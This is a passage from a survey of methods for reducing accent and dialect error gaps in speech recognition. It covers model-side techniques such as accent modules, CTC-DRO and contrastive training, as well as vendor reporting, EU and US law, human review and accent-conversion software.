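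Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained six modules for Whisper-small on L2-ARCTIC, a set of recordings of 24 people from six first-language backgrounds reading the same English sentences. On new speakers and new sentences, the modules lowered WER from 13.8% to 11.8%. Retraining the whole model lowered it to 12.2% but raised WER on audiobooks read by native speakers from 5.8% to 7.9%. With the modules, WER on the audiobooks stayed below 6%.

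Bagat and colleagues got these results by averaging the six modules' corrections, so the system needed no information about the speaker's accent. When they used only the module that matched the accent, the system did worse than with the average. The best mixture gave half the weight to the matching module and divided the rest among the others. Each module was trained on less than three hours of speech from three people, so it may have learned their individual habits along with the accent.

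In *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a router to choose between modules. Early in training, they added 2 to the router's score for the module that matched the speaker's accent label. With five modules and otherwise equal scores, this raises the module's share from 20% to about 65%, so it is trained mostly on one accent. They later removed this bonus, and the router learned to combine the two highest-scoring modules for each recording. Each module also produced its own trial transcript, and training rewarded the router for favouring modules that transcribed well.

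The modules were trained on Common Voice recordings of Australian, Canadian, English, Scottish and American accents. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for these accents and for nine others that were not in the fine-tuning data, including Indian, Malaysian and Singaporean.

| Largest model | Scotland | India | Malaysia | Singapore | Average, trained accents | Average, new accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
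| No modules | 3.9% | 18.5% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| Modules without accent labels | 4.0% | 17.8% | 19.5% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Modules with accent labels | 3.6% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Trial transcripts added | 3.2% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 17.9% | 5.5% | 12.5% |

The full method narrowed the gap between Singapore and Scotland, the worst- and best-served accents, from 20.3 to 14.7 points, though the Scottish figure is based on only ten minutes of speech. Accent labels account for only about a quarter of the improvement on new accents, and modules without labels achieved more. The full model is also 14% larger than the original. When Lee and colleagues compared models of equal size, trained on 600 hours of accented speech alone, WER on new accents fell from 9.5% to 8.7%, a much smaller gain.

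Wrong accent guesses did less harm here than with tags. In a model with a similar design, the router favoured the designated module for 66% of recordings, and its mistakes often involved neighbouring accents, such as when it sent Canadian speakers to the American module. Supplying the true accent lowered the largest model's WER on trained accents from 5.5% to 5.3%. However, the router makes only one choice per recording, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may not suit mixed speech.

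In *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026) assign each of six modules to a type of sound, such as vowels or nasals (sounds like "m" and "n"), instead of to an accent. Many accents change the same sounds, so what a module learns from one accent might help with another. The router chooses two modules for each short slice of audio, so it needs no accent labels and could follow a speaker who switches varieties mid-sentence.

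For each accent in L2-ARCTIC, they trained the model on the other five and tested it on that one.

| | Vietnamese | Korean | Hindi | Average, six accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.2% | 13.5% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| One shared module | 20.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Six sound modules | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The gap between the worst- and best-served accents fell from 20 to 13 points, but the ratio between them rose from 3.2 to 3.5 because Korean speakers gained most. A single shared module accounts for more than four fifths of the average improvement. Dividing the work by sound type seems to help further, though Dahal and colleagues did not test six modules with the work divided arbitrarily. The separate model that labels sound types was correct for only 36% of slices of accented speech, so the modules may not have specialised as intended. The original model's WER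 was 30.8% in the main test and 17.9% in this one, an unexplained difference given that both used the same 24 people.

### Training the encoder to ignore accent

The opposite approach tries to make the encoder's output the same whatever the speaker's accent. In adversarial training, a classifier tries to identify the accent from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to transcribe well and to defeat the classifier. The encoder minimises

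$$L_{\text{transcript}} - \lambda L_{\text{accent}},$$

where the first term is the loss on the transcript, the second is the classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the accent matters. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and it is higher when the model finds the right answer less likely.

The gains have been small. Lee and colleagues reproduce earlier results for models trained on 600 hours of Common Voice. An ordinary model had a WER of 3.87% on accents in its training data and 9.49% on new ones. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 3.83% and 9.30%. The opposite approach, training the model to identify the accent, lowered them to 3.76% and 9.37%. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from FairASR, an adversarial method that reduced gaps between demographic groups without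 much change in overall WER. But FairASR's developers did not report scores for each group, so the gaps could have shrunk partly because recognition got worse for the best-served speakers.

Contrastive training does not need a classifier. Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, take recordings of the same sentence by different people and train the encoder to represent them alike. For recording $i$ and a matching recording $j$, the extra loss is

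$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the encoder's outputs are, and the sum covers all the other recordings that the model is processing at the time. The loss falls when the matching pair becomes more alike or when recordings of different sentences become less alike. No one has to label accents, but several people have to say the same sentence, which rarely happens outside collections of read speech.

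On L2-ARCTIC, this lowered the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from 10.5% to 9.1% on new speakers and sentences. On accents absent from training, WER fell further, from 10.0% to 7.4%, but that test reused sentences from the training set. The first result is more reliable because the extra loss trains the encoder to group recordings by sentence, which could have made familiar sentences easier to recognise in any accent. On new speakers and sentences, the large version of WavLM, a similar model, improved only from 12.5% to 12.3%. Thai and colleagues give no scores for individual accents, so it is unknown whether the worst-served speakers benefited most.

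Their outputs for the same sentence also became 17% less spread out. Herron and colleagues found that a model made more errors on speakers whose sounds were more scattered inside it. Adversarial training did not change this scatter in their study, but contrastive training might reduce it.

Thai and colleagues argue that models handle unfamiliar accents better when they ignore accent than when they use it. They base this on a comparison with Bagat and colleagues' accent modules, which had a word error rate (WER) of 12.6% on new accents. But those modules were attached to Whisper-small, while Thai and colleagues used a wav2vec model that already had a lower WER, 10.0%, before any contrastive training.

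Accent is probably useful information for a recogniser. A word that sounds like "mall" could easily be "mile" from someone who flattens the vowel in "like", but from most other speakers it is almost certainly "mall". An encoder with no information about accent would have to treat both speakers the same, whereas one with it could use it in its early layers to identify the word as "mile" and then discard it. Using accent and hiding it may therefore conflict less than they seem to, if the model is trained to hide accent only in its final layers. Grammar is different, because information that the speaker uses AAE helps the decoder distinguish a genuine "he a pastor" from a misheard "he's a pastor".

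A fair comparison would train the same model three times on the same recordings, once with accent information, once with a penalty for revealing accent, and once with neither. It would test each version on new speakers, sentences and accents, and count errors in dialect grammar separately from other errors. If the penalty reduced pronunciation-related errors but erased more dialect grammar, developers would have to choose based on what the transcripts are for.

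### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recordings, so a small group has little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the average loss of group $g$. A weighted average of the groups' losses can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group. The problem can therefore be rewritten with weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

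$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

Putting all the weight on the worst group at every step would make training lurch between groups, so the algorithm moves the weights gradually:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

For two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and a step size $\eta$ of 1, the numerators are 0.5 × 1.221 = 0.611 and 0.5 × 1.492 = 0.746. Dividing each by their sum, 1.357, gives new weights of about 0.45 and 0.55. Training then updates the model's parameters with the second group counting for slightly more. If that group's loss drops below the other's, the weights start to move back. If the losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.4, the second group would have 98% of the weight after 20 steps.

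This works only if a higher loss means worse recognition. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show in *CTC-DRO* that it often doesn't mean this for models like wav2vec 2.0, which output a character or a blank for each slice of audio. The usual loss for these models, CTC loss, tends to be higher for longer recordings. The two groups in the example might be recognised equally well, with the second group's loss higher only because its recordings are longer. In their experiments, Spanish received a large weight because it had many long recordings, although it was among the best-recognised languages. Noise and other difficulties that training can't overcome have a similar effect. The algorithm keeps adding weight to a group that can't improve, and recognition gets worse for the other groups.

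CTC-DRO makes two corrections. It computes losses on batches with about the same total length of audio, and it slows the growth of weights that are already large:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)}}$$

The weights stop changing when $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is the same for every group. With losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.1$, they settle at 0.3 and 0.7, since $0.2/(0.3+0.1) = 0.4/(0.7+0.1)$. The group with the higher loss gets more weight, but the other keeps a substantial share. With $\alpha = 1$, the same losses would lead to weights of 0 and 1.

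Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on languages rather than accents. They fine-tuned two multilingual models on five sets of six languages, with about an hour of training speech per language. The table gives character error rates for one of the models, Meta's MMS, on four of the sets.

| Worst language in ordinary training | Worst language: ordinary | Worst language: group DRO | Worst language: CTC-DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
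|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| Cantonese | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| Sindhi | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| Japanese | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |

Bartelds and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and language set, including further tests with more data. Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 and the worst language's error rate in seven. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and the average in 13. Its largest improvement was for Cantonese, where the error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. They report that CTC-DRO did not significantly harm the best-served languages.

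The comparison slightly favours CTC-DRO because the researchers used different rules to choose which version of each model to keep. For both DRO methods, they kept the version that most improved the worst language on a separate set of recordings, but for ordinary training they kept the one with the lowest loss. It is also unclear how much of the result would carry over to accents. Accents of one language share a writing system and most of their vocabulary, so their losses are probably easier to compare, and the original group DRO might do better than it did here.

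Group DRO had mixed results in a trial with accents. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on conversations in 26 English accents. With Whisper-large, ordinary fine-tuning produced an average WER of 26.7% and a gap of 30.1 points between the worst- and best-served accents. Group DRO was worse on both measures, at 33.3% and 37.6 points. With Meta's Seamless-medium, it was better on both than ordinary fine-tuning, lowering the average from 40.5% to 26.8% and the gap from 50.8 to 38.2 points.

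Swain and colleagues also combined group DRO with ordinary training and two other methods, and they describe the combination as improving fairness. It had the lowest average WER for all five sizes of Whisper, but in four of the five, the gap between accents was wider than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Whisper-base, the gap grew from 47.9 to 59.8 points while average WER fell from 38.7% to 33.7%. The dataset has only 40 hours of speech, about an hour and a half per accent, so one or two difficult conversations could determine which accent has the highest WER.

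*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to pretraining on untranscribed audio. The model learns by predicting codes for masked stretches of sound, and a randomly generated codebook determines the codes. The method uses four such codebooks as its groups, rather than groups of speakers, and training gives more weight to the codebook whose codes the model predicts least well.

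After fine-tuning on transcribed audiobooks, WER for Portuguese, the worst-served of five languages, was 17.7%, compared with 18.9% when all codebooks were weighted equally. WER for Spanish, the best-served, was 4.3%, compared with 4.6%. Both rates fell by about 6%, so the ratio between them stayed at 4.1. The method seems to improve the model generally without favouring the worst-served language. Khan and colleagues also found that putting all the weight on the hardest codebook gave worse results than equal weighting, much as concentrating on a single language did harm in the CTC-DRO experiments.

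### Adapting to one speaker

A system can also adapt to an individual speaker, regardless of group. Researchers did this long before deep learning by adjusting the acoustic model or the incoming sound to fit the speaker. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (2025) notes that such methods need either dozens of recordings from each person or further training during use. It instead gives an audio language model a few examples of speech with their transcripts in the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so one user's examples can't make recognition worse for anyone else.

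The choice of examples may matter. The paper cites an experiment in which people listening to French-accented English adjusted to the accent when its sounds varied from word to word, but not when they were always the same. If models behave similarly, a few varied sentences would help more than many repetitions of one command.

The examples need correct transcripts. If users produce these by correcting the system's output, the people it serves worst have the most work to do. Ten sentences of 12 words would need about 36 corrections at a WER of 30% but only six at 5%. Users could avoid making corrections by reading set sentences aloud, but then the examples would contain none of their own grammar.

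### Correcting transcripts with a language model

A language model can also check the recogniser's transcript for mistakes. If it has only the text, it must infer what the speaker said from what would make sense. *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction* (2025) describes a system that also gives the language model pronunciation information from the audio and a separate module for each accent. This should help it distinguish a misrecognised word from an unusual one.

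Correction by a language model could repair "taller dollar" when someone has said the name "Tyler Powell", particularly if the name appears elsewhere in the conversation. It could also change a correctly transcribed "growed" to "grew", and an overall WER would hardly reveal this kind of change. In an invented example, an AAE speaker says 1,000 words, and the recogniser correctly transcribes ten features of AAE grammar but makes 200 errors elsewhere. If the language model fixes 40 of those errors but standardises eight of the ten features, WER still falls from 20% to 16.8%. If the reference transcript is standardised too, the eight changes would even count as improvements.

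A trial of error correction should report, for each group, how many errors the correction repairs and how many correct dialect forms it changes. The experiment by Adedeji and colleagues showed that fewer errors overall do not necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups.

### Labels, costs and outside evidence

The methods differ in what they require from developers and in how widely researchers have tested them.

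| Method | Group labels | Cost to other speakers | Evidence beyond the main test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect tags | Needed for training | About one point of WER when the tag is wrong | Three other Arabic collections, but no model without tags |
| Accent modules | Needed for training | Almost none on native audiobooks | New accents from the same collection |
| Sound modules | None | Unknown | New accents from the same collection |
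| Adversarial training | Needed for training | Little change for anyone | New accents from the same collection |
| Contrastive training | None, but needs repeated sentences | Unknown | New accents, with sentences from training |
| CTC-DRO | Needed for training | Little, according to its developers | Several sets of languages, but no accents |
| Examples from the speaker | None, but needs transcripts | None | Several speech collections |
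| Transcript correction | None if it uses only text | May change correct wording | Gap between regions did not consistently close |

Labels are a serious obstacle because most recordings have none, and a label such as "Scottish" doesn't show how strong the accent is. A company may also have good reasons not to record its customers' ethnicity or origin. At Meta, Veliche and Fung (*Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, 2023) avoided the need for labels by sorting recordings into groups of similar voices and giving the model the group's number. They reported improvements for all demographic groups, particularly for different accents. Group DRO could use the same groups, but like Amazon's voice clusters, they may have little to do with accent.

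Accent modules have the best evidence among the methods that need labels. They reduced errors for both well-served and poorly served accents, and in Whisper they barely changed results for native speech. But the gains were modest when Lee and colleagues kept the model the same size, and three of the trials (of accent modules, sound modules and contrastive training) relied on the same 24 people reading aloud and did not test conversation.

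Some of these gains may also be due to chance. In the seed experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, WER for Black speakers varied between seeds by more than most of the gains here. Bartelds and colleagues repeated some of their training with four seeds and found that the largest gains for the worst-served languages persisted. In the L2-ARCTIC trials, models were trained on several different divisions of the speakers, which also gives some protection against chance results. Swain and colleagues report a single result for each model and method, so the contrast between group DRO's failure on Whisper-large and its success on Seamless-medium could be partly due to chance.

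## Remedies outside the model: published testing, law, human review and accent conversion

Most organisations that use speech recognition buy it as a service and can't retrain it. They can still choose a more accurate supplier or have people check the transcripts, and governments can set rules for both. Call centres can also use software that changes a worker's accent before the caller hears it. There is less evidence for these measures than for retraining, and researchers have rarely compared results with and without them.

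### Error rates by group

A buyer who sees only an average error rate can't tell how well a service will work for customers in Glasgow or Lagos. If vendors published an error rate for each accent or dialect group, buyers could compare services, and vendors would have a commercial reason to improve their worst results.

Amazon publishes some test results for different groups of speakers in *Amazon Transcribe*, the AWS service card for the releases current in May 2026. The card describes a test on read speech from 23 groups defined by ancestry, gender and regional dialect, such as Liberian English and New England English. The median word error rate (WER) was 2.4%. The rate for non-native speakers was 4.8%, about four percentage points higher than the 0.9% for native speakers and more than five times as high.

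AWS concludes that the service performs "reasonably well" across groups, but a buyer can't check this from the card, which omits the dataset's name, the number of speakers and the 23 results. Read speech is also much easier to transcribe than conversations such as the home-care visits that Zolnoori and colleagues recorded, where an earlier version of the service did far worse.

Microsoft publishes less about accents. Its *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) advertises consistently strong accuracy across accents but breaks down error rates only by language. The company assessed the fairness of its older service by age and gender, according to its *Speech-to-text fairness information*. In its customer guide, *Use cases for Speech to text*, it acknowledged that some accents may cause errors and promised that "more granular fairness results are coming soon".

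Speechmatics reported that its older Ursa system had a 22% lead over the next-best competitor on the CORAAL interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). That figure helps a buyer choose between vendors, but it doesn't show whether the system is as accurate for AAE speakers as for other speakers.

A useful report would give the number of speakers and the error rate for each accent, with a confidence interval for each rate, and would cover conversation as well as reading. It would identify the system's version and settings, because Haq and colleagues found that settings alone can create a gap. It would also describe how the transcribers treated dialect grammar and give the number of times the system changed it.

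Vendors can test for these gaps even if they don't know their customers' accents or ethnicity. They can pay volunteers who describe themselves, as Meta did for Fair-Speech, or use that public dataset. AWS notes that most of its non-English test sets lack accent or ethnicity labels. Amazon researchers found badly served speakers by grouping similar voices instead, although those groups may not correspond to accents.

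Privacy law can make labelled recordings harder to collect. Meta left out speakers from Illinois, Texas and Washington, three states with laws on biometric data, though its page doesn't give the reason. A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Another objection is that vendors would tune their systems to a published test. Hugging Face's private test sets guard against this, but buyers can't see the score for each accent. An independent tester could publish those scores while keeping the recordings secret and replacing some of them each year. Vendors could still learn a little from each round of scores, but they would struggle to raise their scores much without improving on the accents themselves.

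Outsiders can test commercial systems. *FairLENS* (2024) presents a method and dataset for assessing speech recognition in law enforcement, with results for one open model and 11 commercial ones. Some models were more biased than others, and changing the acoustic conditions could introduce new biases. A police force should therefore want results from recordings like its own, not only from recordings made in a quiet room.

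It is less clear that publishing results narrows the gaps. Speechmatics advertised its accuracy on the data from the 2020 audit, which suggests that a well-known test can make vendors compete on AAE. But Metzger and colleagues found little consistent narrowing across systems released after that audit, and nobody appears to have compared vendors that publish results by group with vendors that don't. Developers may also know about a gap without knowing how to close it. Meta reported in *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* that fine-tuning on its Casual Conversations recordings did not significantly reduce the gaps between groups.

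### European law on hiring and police interviews

The EU AI Act sets duties according to how people use a system. It classes many systems that select or evaluate job applicants as high-risk, so an interview tool that transcribes and scores answers would normally qualify. Lewis Silkin cautions in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every AI system used in employment or law enforcement is high-risk.

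The duties for these uses will apply from 2 December 2027. The July amendments delayed them from 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Providers will then have to use suitably representative data, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for the groups customers will use it on. These descriptions could give employers the breakdown by accent that vendors seldom publish, but the public might not see it.

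The Act sets no maximum error rate and no limit on the gap between groups. A single maximum error rate would be hard to justify. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* (Stoykova, Porter and Beka, 2024) cites Microsoft's guidance that a system with a WER of 5–10% is ready to use and one with a WER of 20% is acceptable. It also cites a study of Chinese air traffic control that judged a character error rate of 3% intolerable because most of the errors involved numbers.

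Stoykova and colleagues argue that software for transcribing police interviews is not high-risk, because plain transcription is not among the law enforcement uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The software doesn't identify the speaker, assess whether evidence is reliable or help a judge interpret the facts. They conclude that it counts as minimal-risk, so the Act only encourages its makers to follow the stricter rules voluntarily. Under this reading, the Act sets no accuracy requirements for software that transcribes a suspect's confession, although it does for software that scores job applicants. Criminal procedure and data protection law still apply to the confession.

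They argue that transcription poses little risk to fundamental rights, assuming that the software produces only a draft and that both a transcriber and the person interviewed verify it. In Norway, their example, the interviewee must confirm and sign the text. Norwegian guidance also calls for confessions and other important statements to be recorded in the person's own words. Whisper tends to standardise informal speech, so a draft could keep the meaning of a confession and still depart from that guidance.

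A signature is weak protection if the person signing is tired, reads poorly or wants to go home. Stoykova and colleagues acknowledge that people often miss an AI system's less obvious mistakes, and that human transcribers also make errors, usually in the prosecution's favour. They recommend keeping the first machine draft alongside the corrected version, which would let a defence lawyer trace where a disputed word came from.

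### American discrimination law

US federal law bans employment discrimination by race and national origin but doesn't list accent separately. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, treats the linguistic characteristics of a national-origin group as part of national origin. An employer can still reject an applicant whose accent would seriously interfere with the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled for the city, which had refused a clerk's job to a Filipino-born man with the top score on the written test because its interviewers thought the public would struggle to understand him.

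That defence fits automated interviews poorly, because a recogniser may mistranscribe an applicant whom customers would understand. The law also doesn't protect every accent equally. A Nigerian accent can indicate national origin, and an AAE speaker could claim racial discrimination, but a white applicant with an Appalachian accent would have a harder case on either ground.

An applicant could argue that the employer treated people differently because of their accents, or that a neutral-looking test excluded one group more often without a good business reason. The second argument, known as disparate impact, suits software better because it doesn't require proof of intent. The applicant would still have to show that the test affected who got hired, which an accuracy gap alone wouldn't prove. Hickman and colleagues, for example, found clear gaps in transcription but no meaningful bias in the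 interview scores. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though applicants can still sue.

No US court or agency appears to have decided whether speech recognition software discriminated against someone because of an accent. The closest case is D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue, which her lawyers filed with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on 19 March 2025 (Public Justice, 2025). Neither agency appears to have announced a ruling or settlement. The *Complaint of Discrimination* alleges discrimination based on disability and race, not national origin. It also argues that HireVue is liable as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent and as an indirect employer. If that argument succeeded, vendors would have a stronger reason to test their own products.

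In a newer complaint from October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that may exclude autistic applicants, but it also raises the concern that Criteria's AI video tools work less well for people with accents and for Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

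HireVue's $3.75 million settlement with people in Illinois who completed its video interviews concerns biometric privacy (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026), not whether the software understood them. A federal judge also refused to dismiss claims of AI hiring discrimination against the software company Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). That case isn't about speech, but it suggests that a court might allow a similar claim over an interview tool to proceed.

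### What reviewers catch

The best-known evidence on how well people transcribe dialect comes from *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), which tested court reporters in Philadelphia. Court reporters write the official record of what witnesses say. They must pass a test with 95% accuracy, but the test relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

The experiment tested 27 reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. They listened to nine AAE speakers, who had recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Each sentence played twice, loudly and clearly, followed by ten seconds of silence. In a summary with the same title, Jones and Kalbfeld report that the reporters transcribed 82.9% of words and 59.5% of whole sentences correctly. In 31% of cases, the transcript changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. One reporter turned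 "he don't be in that neighborhood" into "we going to be in this neighborhood", and another turned "he a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man".

The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing the sentences in "classroom English". They got about a third right, though another figure in the same summary implies fewer than a quarter. Some wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence. A reviewer with the same difficulty could approve a machine transcript that reverses the speaker's meaning, because it reads well.

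The results don't show how often court records contain such errors. Jones and colleagues chose sentences for their AAE grammatical features, which are much less frequent in ordinary conversation. The reporters heard the sentences without any surrounding conversation and couldn't ask a speaker to repeat anything. In a real courtroom they may ask, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that many felt discouraged from doing so. The experiment also had no matching set of Standard English sentences, so it can't show how much worse the reporters did because of dialect.

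Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, found that both human and AI private transcription services made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, so paying for a human transcript doesn't remove the gap. The mistakes often changed or hid meaning in ways that mattered legally.

Choosing reviewers who know the dialect might help more, but the evidence is mixed. Black court reporters were not significantly more accurate than white ones, and many said they didn't speak the dialect themselves. The team also tested seven lawyers, and the Inquirer reported that the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Jones has helped to develop a training course for transcribers. Testing transcribers before and after the course would show whether it works.

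Even an exact transcript can mislead a reader who doesn't know the dialect. *Black English for Lawyers* describes a 2021 case in which a federal appeals court treated a defendant's "Yea" to a message asking if he was "tryna get" a gun as evidence of an attempt. In African American English, "tryna" can simply mean wanting to do something.

All these people were writing or reading transcripts, not correcting a machine's draft. A reviewer with a draft and the recording has more information, but may also trust the draft too much. Stoykova and colleagues describe an experiment in which Harrington ran mock police interviews through three commercial systems, whose error rates ranged from about 14% to 34%. The rates did not differ significantly by accent, but the kinds of errors the systems made on non-standard accents may have been harder to correct.

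Automatic drafts save less time when they contain more errors. In one study that Stoykova and colleagues cite, an experienced transcriber needed about 11 minutes to type up three minutes of audio, but only 3.5 to 6.5 minutes to correct Whisper's draft. Another found that correcting a draft with a word error rate of 30% was no faster than transcribing from scratch. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time per recording would therefore leave more errors in the transcripts of people whose speech the software transcribes least accurately.

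### Confidence warnings and easier correction

Software can direct reviewers to the words that are most likely to be wrong. Amazon Transcribe gives each word a confidence score, and customers can send low-scoring passages to a person. If $E$ is the original error rate, $f$ the share of errors that the software flags and $c$ the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, the remaining error rate is

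$$E_{\text{after}} = E\,(1 - fc).$$

In an invented example, the error rate before review is 10% for speakers of the standard variety and 20% for speakers of a dialect. The software flags 60% of the errors in the standard speech and reviewers correct 90% of those, which leaves an error rate of 4.6%. It flags 50% of the errors in the dialect speech and reviewers correct 60% of those, which leaves 14%. Both transcripts improve, but the dialect error rate goes from twice the standard rate to about three times. The calculation assumes that reviewers never change a correct word, which is doubtful when the word is dialect.

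Confidence scores carry some information about who gets poor transcripts, and Amazon's researchers relied on them to find badly served speakers. But scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for a minority of speakers. Suppose 90% of the words with a score of 0.9 come from standard speakers and 10% from dialect speakers. If 92% of the standard speakers' words and 72% of the dialect speakers' words are correct, then 90% are correct overall and the scores look accurate. AWS recalibrates its scores with each model update, but its service card doesn't report whether they are equally reliable for different accents.

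Errors that replace dialect with standard wording may be especially hard to flag, because a system that assigns the standard wording a much higher probability could write it with high confidence. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers drafts with known dialect errors, showing confidence warnings to half the reviewers, and counting how many errors each group corrected.

For voice commands, the speaker is often the best reviewer. Microsoft advises developers to let people try again after an error and to show or read back what the system heard before it sends a message or takes another action. A read-back would have caught the dictated message that reversed one participant's meaning in the study by Mengesha and colleagues. However, it adds a few seconds to every request and takes more time for people who often have to correct the system.

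Repeating a request helps only if the next attempt might go differently. If a system fails on 20% of requests because of passing noise, it would fail twice in a row about 4% of the time. If it fails because it can't recognise how someone says a street name, it may fail every time. Developers can add unusual names to a custom vocabulary, but for other words, a user needs a way to type or reach a person. Offering these options after a second failure would spare people the repeated attempts that Liang and Wassink documented. Microsoft's guide doesn't report results by accent for any of these designs.

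### Changing the speaker's accent

Accent conversion software changes how a worker sounds to the listener during a call. One neural network on the worker's computer picks out the speech sounds from the microphone, and another generates the same words in a different accent that is meant to keep the worker's pitch, tone and emotion. The software has to do this within a fraction of a second. A longer delay would give it more context for an unclear sound but would make the two people talk over each other.

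Call centres are the main market for accent conversion. Sanas, a Californian company, sells conversion software for workers who speak to customers abroad. Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre operators, said in early 2025 that it was introducing the software for workers in India.

No one appears to have published an independent trial of such a product in a working call centre. Researchers could switch the software on for a random half of calls, then compare how often callers in each half asked for repetition, got their problem solved or insulted the worker. The other calls should still have noise removal, which call-centre software often includes, because clearer sound alone could account for some of the benefit. Researchers should also count the words the software gets wrong, because callers may know to ask again when they hear an unfamiliar accent but might not question a mistake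 in a smooth American voice.

Supporters say accent-conversion software protects workers from abuse. Sanas's founders have said they got the idea after a friend faced hostility over his accent in a call-centre job. Indian call centres have also long trained staff to change their accents, and software could spare workers the effort of keeping up a changed accent throughout a shift.

Critics object that the software changes the worker's accent when the problem is the caller's prejudice. Lin and colleagues argue similarly that speech technology built around a standard variety requires "acoustic assimilation" from everyone else. People also adjust to unfamiliar accents when they hear enough of them, but callers who hear only converted voices don't get that practice.

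Both sides could be right, because today's workers could face less abuse and still be unfairly expected to sound American. Letting workers decide when to use the software would answer part of the objection. But if managers reward shorter calls or higher customer ratings, and the software improves these, workers may feel they have little choice but to use it.

The same technology could convert speech before it reaches a recogniser, much as some users put on a "white voice" for Siri. This might reduce errors for people with strong accents, but the converter would first have to identify the sounds correctly, which is already the hard part of recognition. Conversion would also leave dialect grammar unchanged.
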